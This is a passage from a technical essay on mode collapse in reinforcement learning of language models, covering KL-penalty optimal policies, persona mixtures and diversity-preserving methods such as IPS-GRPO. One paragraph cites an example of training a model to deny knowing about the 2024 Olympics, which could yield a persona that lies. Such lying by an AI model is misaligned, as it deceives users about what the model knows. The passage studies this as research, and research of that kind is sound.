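Sampling adds randomness to the drift, and this randomness can eliminate either answer. The proof that a worse output can take over assumes a single best output, but the runaway streak in the example doesn't depend on which output is better. With two equally good outputs, rewards of 1, no baseline and a learning rate of 1, the policy has about an 82 percent chance of only ever drawing the output it drew first. Using the group average as the baseline removes this effect once every reply is correct, because all advantages are then zero. While wrong replies still appear, training on each batch reinforces only the correct answers sampled in it.

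### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, present collapse as a structural consequence of maximizing expected reward, with no need for poor exploration or noise. Their central theorem concerns a softmax policy that follows the exact ordinary gradient. For any two outcomes *i* and *j*, with probabilities *p* and advantages *a*,

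d/d*t* log(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*) = *pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*.

The theorem is correct. Each logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, and subtracting one logit's rate from the other's gives the equation. But there are problems with the conclusions Sinha and colleagues draw from it.

They argue that once one outcome has the largest *pa*, its log-ratio to every other outcome grows linearly, so its probability grows exponentially relative to theirs. This requires the gap between the *pa* values not to shrink, and they suppose that an outcome's advantage might hold steady while its probability rises. But an outcome that gains probability pulls the average reward towards its own, which shrinks its advantage. In the two-output example, *pa* for the better output falls from 0.125 at the start to 0.045 when its probability reaches 90 percent and 0.005 at 99 percent. The odds end up growing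 roughly in proportion to *t*, so their logarithm grows only like log *t*. The log-ratio grows linearly under the natural gradient, where its rate of growth is *rᵢ* − *rⱼ*.

Sinha and colleagues also write that the initial values of *pa* determine which outcome wins, and that the process has "a point of no return". The slow run of Mei and colleagues (2020) is a counterexample. Initially, *pa* is about 0.038 for the output with reward 0.9 and 0.009 for the output with reward 1.0, so by Sinha and colleagues' account the 0.9 output should win for good. It leads for thousands of updates, but as the worst output's probability falls toward zero, the policy's average reward rises above 0.9 and the 0.9 output's advantage turns negative. This happens once the best output is more than eight times as likely as the worst. With exact gradients and a single best output, the starting point determines how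 long training takes but not which output wins. Sinha and colleagues are right that when outcomes tie for best, the likelier one wins under the ordinary gradient. They are also right in practice when a run ends before the best output takes the lead.

Their claim that collapse doesn't require unequal rewards needs a similar qualification. If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. The more likely of two equally rewarded outcomes gains probability only while the policy still produces some outcome with a lower reward.

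Contrary to the abstract, collapse can depend on both entropy regularization and the optimization algorithm. An entropy bonus changes the objective, and Mei and colleagues (2020) prove that the ordinary gradient then converges to the mixed policy that maximizes the new objective. The theorem requires that the objective "remains expected return", but this condition excludes the bonuses and penalties that the theorem supposedly covers. The algorithm matters because the exact natural gradient preserves ties that the ordinary gradient breaks.

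The factor *p* in the update gives more probable outcomes larger updates, which explains how the ordinary gradient breaks ties. Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to this factor, but it can't be the general cause, because the natural gradient removes it from the logit updates and concentrates probability much faster than the ordinary gradient when rewards differ. Their remedy, which divides each reward by the estimated frequency of its outcome, instead works by making the reward depend on the policy, so the argument for a deterministic optimum no longer applies.

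In one of their experiments, a policy moves through a grid with two endpoints of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the policy reached both endpoints early on, but by the end almost all its samples went to the one with more paths. The ordinary gradient drifts in the same direction, although luck may also have contributed, because GRPO learns from small groups of samples. The result also shows that an entropy bonus doesn't necessarily keep a policy sampling both endpoints.

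### Blaming the update equation

Turner and Einhorn (2023) offer a different explanation in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. They consider a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The advantage is the reward minus an estimate of the average reward, which in their example is set to the latest reward after every episode. Each episode adds the advantage to the logit of the chosen word.

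The estimate starts at 0, and the policy starts at 50/50 between "wedding" and "party". The model picks "wedding", which has an advantage of 1, and its probability rises to 73 percent. The estimate is now 1, so when the model picks "party", the advantage is −0.5 and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82 percent. The estimate drops to 0.5. The next time the model picks "wedding", the reward again exceeds the estimate, and the probability rises to 88 percent. Every return to "wedding" after "party" brings another increase, so the same difference in reward can raise the logit without limit. Turner and Einhorn object to this because they think reward shapes the network's internal mechanisms, and they want a single kind of event to have a finite effect.

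An alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), compares each reward with an estimate for the chosen action instead of an estimate for the whole policy. Once the estimate for "wedding" reaches its reward of 1, the update is zero. In the example, each logit rises by its reward and then stops, leaving "wedding" at about 62 percent. The final policy is proportional to π₀ exp(*r*), the same policy the natural gradient reaches at *t* = 1.

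Several readers replied that oscillating value estimates don't cause collapse. One pointed out that a constant learning rate is known to keep an average from settling, and that the definition of advantage is sound. Turner answered that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate, so the oscillation did cause collapse in his example.

The example shows that the readers were right, because a perfect estimate removes the oscillation but leaves the drift. If "wedding" has probability *p*, two successive picks differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and each switch raises the log-odds of "wedding" by 0.5. The expected increase per episode is therefore about *p*(1 − *p*). If the exact average, 0.5 + 0.5*p*, replaces the oscillating estimate, picking "wedding" raises its logit by 0.5(1 − *p*), and picking "party" lowers the logit of "party" by 0.5*p*. Weighted by their probabilities, these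 changes also add up to *p*(1 − *p*), the same rate as the ordinary gradient in the two-output example.

ACTDE stops the drift because it does not follow the gradient of expected reward. Subtracting the same baseline from every action's reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, but ACTDE subtracts a different baseline for each action, which biases the gradient. Another reader noted that earlier work had also used action-dependent baselines, with a correction term to cancel the bias. ACTDE omits the correction, and the remaining bias preserves the mixture.

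A finite update can still produce a near-deterministic policy if the rewards are far enough apart. In Turner and Einhorn's example, one action has a reward of 10 and another has a reward of 100. They put the final probability of the first at 0.02 percent, but their own formula gives about 10⁻³⁹. The scale of the rewards determines whether ACTDE keeps any useful variety. Readers also questioned whether variety is always desirable, since the policy should collapse completely if one action saves a life and another is murder.

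Einhorn tested the idea on a very small transformer with two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect", which played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Alternating earned the most reward, and PPO learned to do it immediately. ACTDE didn't consistently settle on a fixed strategy. Over ten trials, it tended to alternate at first and then drift very slowly towards either a softmax over returns or an even split. After a run with different rewards, Turner and Einhorn suspect that it drifts towards the even split, which they say would be disappointing. A policy that splits evenly has variety because it has lost what it learned about the rewards. The results were also sensitive to implementation details.

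They had hoped to compare the two methods on pretrained language models playing a text adventure, but the models couldn't learn the game. Turner later added a footnote saying he now thought reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for collapse in language models than he had believed when he wrote the analysis.

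## What a KL penalty changes, and the Bayesian reading of it

A KL penalty reduces an output's net reward as the policy makes that output more probable. The best policy therefore keeps some probability on every output the reference model could produce, though the amount may be too small to matter.

### Deriving the tilted distribution

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximizes

*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

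where π₀ is the reference model. The logarithms are natural, so the divergence is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The best policy is the tilted distribution

*q*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* gives a proof that needs no calculus.

1. Take the logarithm of the formula for *q* and solve for the reward. This gives *r*(*y*) = β log [*q*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*.
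2. Put this expression into the objective in place of *r*(*y*). The terms in π₀ cancel and leave *J*(π) = β log *Z* − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*)/*q*(*y*)].
3. The sum that remains is the KL divergence of π from *q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals *q*. Because *Z* doesn't depend on π, *q* is the only policy that reaches the maximum, which is β log *Z*.

Because the equation in step 2 holds for every policy, a policy's shortfall from the maximum is always β times its divergence from *q*, so raising the penalized objective is the same as reducing that divergence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that each exact gradient step on the penalized objective is likewise a step towards *q*. The penalty itself uses a different divergence, the policy's divergence from the reference model.

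### The same rewards at three values of beta

Suppose the reference model gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 1.2. With β = 1, we multiply these probabilities by *e*⁰ = 1, *e*¹ ≈ 2.72 and *e*^1.2 ≈ 3.32, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.17. Dividing each result by their sum gives the first tilted policy in the table.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 1.2) | Entropy in bits |
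|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1.38 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| β = 0.02 | about 10⁻²⁵ | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.003 |

At β = 1, the best policy is more varied than the reference model because the reward is higher for outputs the reference model rarely produces. At β = 0.02, the best policy is near-deterministic.

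The penalty fails to prevent this because it is bounded. A policy that always gives C diverges from the reference model by log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, and further training cannot increase that. At β = 1, the penalty is 3 points of reward, far more than C is worth. At β = 0.02, it is 0.06. Always giving C then scores 1.14, and *q* scores less than 0.00001 higher. Sinha and colleagues describe the KL penalty as merely opposing the pressure towards collapse, so that developers must tune it carefully, and this example supports that description.

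*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this with a proof that KL penalties prevent mode collapse. The proof correctly shows that *q* gives nonzero probability to every output that the reference model does. But at β = 0.02, the probability of A is about 10⁻²⁵, which is too small for anyone to ever see A in a sample.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The tilted distribution has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues match the two term by term.

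The prior is the reference model, and the hypotheses are the possible outputs. For the evidence, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes/no variable, written *O*, which marks whether an output counts as optimal. They stipulate that

*p*(*O* = 1 | *y*) = exp(*r*(*y*)),

with rewards that are never above zero, so that the right-hand side is a valid probability. The posterior is the distribution over outputs given that *O* = 1. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)), which is the tilted distribution for β = 1. For other values of beta, we divide the reward by β first.

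In one example from Korbak and colleagues, *r*(*y*) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The likelihood exp(*r*(*y*)) is then an actual probability, and *q* describes what the reference model would write given that the text is inoffensive. Most rewards, such as a point for a correct answer, aren't the log-probability of any event, so exp(*r*/β) is a likelihood only because someone has chosen to treat it as one. Korbak and colleagues call exponentiating the reward the standard approach, but they also mention others. If a chatbot must never swear, for example, the target can be the reference model with all the swearing removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

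The example with A, B and C shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on β. Subtracting 1.2 from every reward leaves *q* unchanged and makes the rewards −1.2, −0.2 and 0. At β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.30, 0.82 and 1, which is weak evidence. At β = 0.02, they are about 10⁻²⁶, 0.00005 and 1. Each of these is the β = 1 likelihood raised to the 50th power, as if there had been 50 independent observations with the same likelihoods, even though the rewards are the same and nobody has observed anything more.

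Some developers have set the strength of the evidence according to how far they wanted the model to move. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how the first paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models used a target KL divergence instead of a fixed beta. A controller raised beta by up to 2 percent per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. The data determine how far the posterior moves from the prior in ordinary inference, but here the developers chose that distance and the controller adjusted the strength of the evidence to match. The concentration of the resulting policy therefore doesn't measure how much the model has learned about the task.

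Korbak and colleagues still find the Bayesian view useful because it separates what they call modelling (choosing a target distribution) from inference (getting a network to approximate it). A model can therefore collapse either because its target is concentrated or because training fails to approximate a broader target.

They also admit that the view doesn't explain some findings. In one set of experiments, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The tilted distribution predicts this when the tilt is slight, with reward rising by about σ√(2 × KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. The formula is exact for any beta if the rewards are normally distributed. But this doesn't explain why a real training run, whose policy may be far from *q* at any given time, should show the same pattern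 throughout.

### Why the target is often concentrated

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can still lead to distribution collapse, since at β = 0.02 the exact posterior is itself collapsed. Korbak and colleagues' claim that the penalty avoids collapse is therefore too strong. The inference is still correct in that case, because strong evidence should concentrate a posterior.

GX-Chen and colleagues ask how often this happens under the settings that developers use. They compare two outputs at a time, because *Z* then cancels:

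log [*q*(*a*)/*q*(*b*)] = log [π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*)] + [*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]/β.

If the reference model gives two outputs the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the target makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They conclude that for typical settings the target is highly concentrated around the outputs with the highest reward.

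Long texts complicate this conclusion, because the reference model gives any particular long text a tiny probability. If it gives each token of a 500-token reply a probability of one half, the whole reply has probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. A policy that always gave this reply would have a divergence of 347 nats, and at β = 0.001 the penalty would be 0.35. If the reply scores only 0.1 more than the typical alternative, the penalty outweighs the gain, and *q* doesn't collapse onto the reply until β falls below about 0.0003. Suppose instead that all replies with bullet points score 0.1 more than the rest, and that the reference model uses bullet points one time in a hundred. The penalty for switching to them entirely is only 0.005. At the same β, a policy may therefore use bullet points in every reply and still vary its wording.

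When two outputs have the same reward, the last term of the equation is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of beta. In the prime-number example, if the reference model gives 13 a higher probability than 17, lowering beta makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between 13 and 17. As beta approaches zero, *q* approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers and rescaled. All policies that are always correct get the same expected reward, but even a very small KL penalty favors this one among them.

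*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the later conference version of the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, lists equal rewards among the common settings that tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region. This is true only if the reference model already gives one correct answer much higher probability than the others, a condition that the 2025 version states. If the reference model gives 11, 13, 17 and 19 equal probabilities, the target does too. Equal rewards preserve both the variety and the biases in the reference model's distribution over correct answers.

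When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two outputs are equally probable under *q* when the higher-reward output's advantage in reward equals β times the logarithm of the other output's reference probability divided by its own. For B and C, this β is 0.2/log 5, or about 0.124. Above that value, the best policy produces B more often than C because B is more probable under the reference model, and below it, the best policy produces C more often because C has the higher reward.

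GX-Chen and colleagues use the same condition to derive a remedy, which they call mode anchored reward augmentation. It picks the good output that the reference model gives most often and adjusts the rewards of the other good outputs so that all of them are equally probable under *q*. If B and C both count as good, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.02 the adjusted reward of C is 1 + 0.02 × log 5, or about 1.03, down from 1.2. The target then splits its probability evenly between B and C. This works only because the adjusted rewards depend on the reference model, whereas a fixed reward for quality does not.

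### Reversing the divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, averages over outputs of the trained policy. The forward KL averages over outputs of the reference model, so it penalizes a policy heavily for dropping something that the reference model often gives. People therefore often recommend the forward version for preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it leads to a different optimum,

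π(*y*) = β π₀(*y*) / [Λ − *r*(*y*)],

where Λ is a number just large enough to make the probabilities add up to one. For A, B and C at β = 0.1, this gives about 0.06, 0.12 and 0.82. Compared with the reverse penalty, A keeps a noticeable share, but the best policy puts more on C, 82 percent instead of 60. At β = 0.02, C has 96 percent. Outputs with equal rewards also keep their reference ratios under the forward penalty. It protects against near-total loss of an output much better than the reverse penalty does, but it doesn't guarantee an even spread.

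Dymetman attributes more of the problem to the reverse divergence. For pass/fail rewards, he takes the reference model restricted to valid outputs as the natural target. Training can't minimize the reverse divergence from this target directly, because the divergence is infinite whenever the policy has any chance of producing an invalid output. The standard objective only approaches the target as beta shrinks. Dymetman argues that if the network also can't represent the target exactly, the reverse divergence drives the policy to concentrate on outputs that are very likely to be valid instead of covering all the valid ones.

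GX-Chen and colleagues accept that this happens when the policy is too simple for its target. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks will settle on one peak under the reverse divergence and spread across both under the forward one. But a sufficiently flexible policy can match such a target under either divergence, and GX-Chen and colleagues regard large pretrained models as flexible. Dymetman explains how a policy can be narrower than *q*, while GX-Chen and colleagues explain why *q* itself is often narrow, so both explanations could be true of the same training run.

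### Penalties that don't do what the formula requires

The tilted distribution is the optimum only if training uses the penalty in the formula. The exact divergence is a sum over all possible texts, which is too large to compute, so training software estimates it from the tokens the model samples. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of the policy's probability for the sampled text divided by the reference model's. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the estimate's effect on training depends on where the software puts it.

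If the software subtracts the estimate from the reward, the update is correct on average. But if it adds the estimate to the loss (the quantity it differentiates to get the update), the penalty has no effect on the average update, whatever the value of beta. The estimate has the same derivative as log π(*y*), and that derivative averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities sum to one. When Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with the estimate in the loss, training became unstable at several values of beta.

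GRPO puts a different estimate in the loss. Shah and colleagues found that this estimate trained stably but that its gradient is not the gradient of the intended penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that GRPO may estimate the forward divergence by accident. So we can't determine the target from a published value of beta without also knowing how the software applied the penalty. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the versions with correct gradients performed better, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

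### Stopping early instead of adding a penalty

The tilted distribution is also relevant to the many recipes that have no KL penalty. If natural-gradient training without a penalty starts from the reference model and stops at time *t*, it reaches the tilted distribution with β = 1/*t*. For outputs A, B and C, stopping at *t* = 1, 10 or 50 gives the policies in the table for β = 1, 0.1 and 0.02. The Bayesian reading also applies, with each unit of training time counting as one more repetition of the same evidence.

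*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends this connection to decisions over many steps. It considers an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. As the bonus shrinks, the policies that are optimal with it follow a natural-gradient flow towards a policy that is optimal without it. If several policies tie for best without the bonus, the flow leads to the one with the most entropy, using a generalized entropy that the paper defines.

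We can also calculate what happens when a natural-gradient run has a penalty and stops early. The policy at time *t* is then the tilted distribution for an effective beta of

β / (1 − exp(−β*t*)).

With β = 0.001 and *t* = 10, the effective beta is 0.1005, compared with 0.1 without a penalty. A weak penalty hardly matters until training time approaches 1/β, which is 1,000 here. This fits with *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which observes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training when the divergence reaches a chosen threshold. The paper cites a finding that, at a given KL distance, a penalty lets the policy earn a higher score from the reward model but doesn't improve the true quality that the score is supposed to measure.

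The equivalence requires exact natural-gradient updates and a separate logit for every output. It doesn't hold for the ordinary gradient, which in the earlier example moved two correct answers from a 60/40 split to 83/17. No tilted distribution for that reward has an 83/17 split. Exact training to convergence with a KL penalty would restore the 60/40 split, whereas stopping early only limits the drift.

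### Tilting a mixture of personas

So far, the prior has been a distribution over outputs. The persona hypothesis adds an assumption about where this distribution comes from, namely that the model first settles on a character and then writes what that character would write. If persona *k* has weight *wₖ* and would give output *y* with probability π*ₖ*(*y*), the reference model is the mixture

π₀(*y*) = Σ *wₖ* π*ₖ*(*y*).

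*R²A* (2026) similarly writes the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues as a distribution over persona states combined with a distribution over behaviour given each state. It adds that the two parts describe the network's behaviour and need not correspond to separate modules within it.

Multiplying the mixture by exp(*r*(*y*)/β) multiplies each persona's part of it. Let *Zₖ* be the average of exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over the outputs of persona *k*. The tilted distribution is again a mixture, with two changes:

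- the new weight of persona *k* is proportional to *wₖ* *Zₖ*, so personas whose outputs score well gain weight;
- the new output distribution of persona *k* is π*ₖ*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Zₖ*, so each persona shifts towards its own best-scoring outputs.

For example, suppose a careful persona has weight 0.2 and answers a certain question correctly 90 percent of the time, while a careless persona has weight 0.8 and answers it correctly 30 percent of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

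| Policy | Weight of careful persona | Careful persona correct | Careless persona correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| β = 1 | 30% | 96% | 54% | 66% |
| β close to 0 | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even when the policy is always correct, the careless persona still has more weight than the careful one. To answer a single question correctly, the policy only has to act as a careless persona that happens to get that question right. If the question has only one correct answer, the policy always gives that answer, but its distribution over personas has become more even than it was before.

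The output probabilities would be the same whether or not the network actually simulates a mixture of characters. A network could instead produce the tilted distribution by computing the expected reward *r*(*y*) of each possible answer *y* and sampling answers in proportion to π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

### Whether different prompts share a persona

The careful persona becomes dominant if one persona gives many answers. Suppose the model answers five such questions correctly, the same persona gives all five answers, and each persona's successes are independent of one another. The careful persona's weight is then proportional to 0.2 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.118, and the careless persona's to 0.8 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. The careful persona therefore has 98 percent of the total weight. Expected accuracy on a sixth question of the same kind that was not in training rises from 42 to 89 percent.

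The theorem about KL penalties doesn't imply this result. The optimum it describes reweights the outputs for each prompt separately, and the model answers each prompt in a separate sample, so the objective doesn't require the same persona to answer all five. If every prompt had its own parameters, the careful persona's weight would be 43 percent on each of the five training questions in the limit of small beta, and would stay at 20 percent on the sixth. The 98 percent figure depends on a further hypothesis about generalization, that training on different prompts updates a single shared belief about who is speaking.

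The "fine-tuning = conditioning" view that Marks and colleagues describe is a strong version of this hypothesis. It treats the reply *y* that the model trains on as evidence, and the likelihood of *y* under a persona is the probability that the persona would write it. This view is natural when a model learns from replies that people wrote, because those replies carry information from outside the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes *y* itself, and a sample from its own distribution isn't evidence about which persona ought to speak. The outside information comes from the reward, which determines which samples training reinforces. The persona update therefore relies on the same stipulation as the tilted distribution, that reward counts as evidence and that beta or the length of training determines its strength.

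How far the persona weights move together across prompts depends on what the network's parameters control. If training could change only one number, the careful persona's weight on all prompts, reward maximization would raise it to 100 percent. The persona distribution would then be peaked, but accuracy would stop at 90 percent and the careful persona's replies would be as varied as before. If the model instead had separate parameters for every output, accuracy on the training questions would reach 100 percent, and the outputs could collapse while the careless persona kept most of its weight. A real network shares some parameters across prompts and can also learn responses to particular prompts, so it presumably lies between these extremes.

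Marks and colleagues give an example in which the persona depends on the question. A pretrained model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it might simulate Bob for questions about the Olympics and Alice for most others. Both fit the training data, but only the first changes the character of the persona that answers the other questions.

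*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of an unsafe persona in one domain, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and measured how often replies in that domain and in others fitted the persona. When training could change every layer, the two rates often rose together along a straight line, after a standard transformation of the percentages. When training could change only three consecutive layers, the persona spread more readily to other domains if those layers were early in the network than late. The straight-line relationship supports the idea that prompts share a persona to some extent. The effect of the layers is harder to explain as Bayesian conditioning, because the examples provide the same evidence whichever layers training changes.

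Marks and colleagues themselves consider "fine-tuning = conditioning" somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models have some internal features that their pretrained versions lack. They also cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Reweighting existing personas would not produce that ability if none of them had it.

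## Training experiments that measure and alter collapse

Researchers can test whether the objective causes collapse by changing one of its terms and training again with the same model, data and algorithm. If it does, the amount of variety in the trained policy's outputs should change. If different algorithms produce policies with different amounts of variety under the same reward, the objective can't be the whole cause.

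### Training with and without a KL penalty

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 models to answer questions about databases by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language. The model could run a draft query and see the result before submitting a final one. A reply could earn up to 3.8 points, with 2.0 for a final query that returned the right rows and the rest for smaller goals such as valid syntax and the right choice of tables. They used a version of GRPO with 16 attempts at each question.

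Two runs with the smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, differed only in the KL penalty. One run had no penalty. The other set beta to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. Without the penalty, policy entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10, collapsing within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the penalty, entropy fell only to 0.20, and the model was still improving after step 100 and finished 2.09 percentage points more accurate. Both runs used asymmetric clipping, which is meant to keep entropy up by protecting unlikely tokens, but it did not prevent the collapse in the first run.

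A beta of 0.005 is too weak to preserve wrong answers, because a 2-point gap in reward multiplies the odds of the better reply by *e*⁴⁰⁰ in the tilted distribution. A weak penalty can still maintain the ratios among replies with equal scores, which may explain the extra entropy. The schedule also ends at zero, so both runs finish with the same objective, which does not protect the second run's remaining entropy. The penalty delayed the collapse, and Kakkar and colleagues describe it as preserving entropy for about twice as long. This evidence comes from a single pair of runs on one task.

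The larger model, with 31 billion parameters, had an entropy of only 0.17 before this training and ended between 0.02 and 0.08. It was already instruction-tuned, so its low entropy came largely from earlier training. Its attempts at a question were so alike that usually all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed. At each step, typically only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups of attempts contained any difference in reward to learn from.

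### Entropy and performance

The most cited measurements come from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE and PRIME), always without a KL penalty. Entropy fell almost immediately in all of them and kept falling towards zero. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had dropped by 73 percent and the models had made 76 percent of their eventual gain in performance. A simple equation fitted the two curves:

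*R* = −*a* exp(*H*) + *b*,

where *R* is performance on held-out problems, *H* is policy entropy in nats, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. As entropy falls, performance rises towards *b* − *a*, which it reaches when entropy is zero. If the equation holds, a run has a ceiling that researchers can estimate early on, because the model runs out of entropy.

The two percentages fit the equation well. Suppose that entropy starts at 0.4 and ends near zero. Losing 73 percent of it should then bring

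(exp(0.4) − exp(0.108)) / (exp(0.4) − 1) ≈ 77 percent

of the total gain, whatever *a* and *b* are. But this is weaker support than it looks. Entropy and performance both change quickly at the start of training and slowly later, and any two curves of that kind will trace out a smooth relation when plotted against each other. A good fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy pays for the gain in performance.

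Methods that slow the loss of entropy are a better test of whether models must give up entropy to improve. If they must, these methods should produce worse models. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, gives results for two methods that Cui and colleagues designed to slow this loss. They beat ordinary GRPO by 2.0 percent on average with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 percent with a 32-billion-parameter one. On two sets of hard competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the larger model's improvement was about 15 percent. So the equation describes runs in which nobody intervenes, and its ceiling isn't a limit on what the model can learn.

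Petrenko and colleagues found that a run's entropy throughout training predicts its accuracy better than its entropy at the end. Runs with low entropy throughout ended with lower test accuracy, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about equally well. The equation can't express this because it contains only the current entropy. The pattern was clearer on a tool-use task than on mathematics, where the researchers suspect earlier training had already optimized the models heavily for the benchmark.

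These results fit the earlier point about ties, since a correctness reward leaves a policy free to vary its reasoning.

### Scaling the reward by how common an answer is

Sinha and colleagues' method, IPS-GRPO (IPS stands for inverse probability scaling), divides each reply's reward by the share of replies in its group that give the same answer, then runs GRPO as usual.

Suppose a problem has two valid answers, and in a group of eight replies six give answer A and two give answer B. Ordinary GRPO gives every reply a reward of 1, so all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. With the scaling, each A reply gets a reward of 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and each B reply gets 1/0.25, or 4. The group average is 2, so the advantages are about −0.67 for A and +2 for B before GRPO normalizes them. Training makes B more probable until the two answers are equally common.

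The main test with a language model used HypoSpace, a benchmark of small problems that each have a known, complete list of valid answers. The model has to propose causal graphs that fit the results of interventions, block structures that fit a view from above, or logical formulas that fit observations. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, with a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for anything else, and a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. They measured what share of each problem's valid answers appeared in the trained model's samples. They also tested FlowRL, an existing method that tries to make the probability of each answer match its reward. All three methods used the same rewards for each answer, the same sampling budget and the same KL regularization.

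| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The figures are averages over five runs. Since GRPO and IPS-GRPO differ only in how they scale the reward, the comparison is good evidence that the objective is a cause of collapse in this setting. FlowRL is also designed to produce a varied distribution, but it recovered about as few answers as GRPO did. An objective with a varied optimum is evidently not enough to prevent collapse if training doesn't reach that optimum.

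The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the table. On causal graphs, Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and a limit on the scaling. All 15 beat GRPO's 16.0 percent, but the 43.9 percent in the table is the best of them. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO recovered only 17.6 percent, presumably because four samples give a poor estimate of how common an answer is. With the limit at 0.2, recovery was 44 percent for groups of 16, 26 percent for groups of 32 and 42 percent for groups of 64, which is hard to explain as a smooth trade-off.

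In a second test, a policy moved through a grid with several equally high peaks of reward. Every method had an entropy bonus. On a two-dimensional grid with four peaks, GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one peak, while IPS-GRPO found all four. IPS-GRPO's distance from a target distribution proportional to reward was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the others. (These are probably averages per grid cell, since a policy with all its probability on one of four equal peaks would be at a total distance of at least 1.5.) In four dimensions the gap was much smaller, 0.00037 against 0.00052. The measure also favours IPS-GRPO by design. A policy could maximize expected reward, spread evenly over all the peaks, and still miss the target, because maximizing expected reward doesn't require probabilities proportional to reward.

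The third test used a very small model (5.27 million parameters) that wrote chemical structures as text. The reward combined predicted binding to a viral protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Within 10,000 reward evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 different molecules that scored above 0.80, while REINVENT, the standard method in this field, found 5,695. Above 0.85, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. On a harder version of the task, which allowed only certain kinds of reaction and 5,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found 1.

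These experiments are weaker evidence about the cause of collapse than the ones on HypoSpace. REINVENT isn't GRPO, so the algorithm differed as well as the scaling. And a method that finds one good molecule in 5,000 attempts has mostly failed to find good answers, rather than collapsed onto them.

### Adjusting the reward to even out good answers

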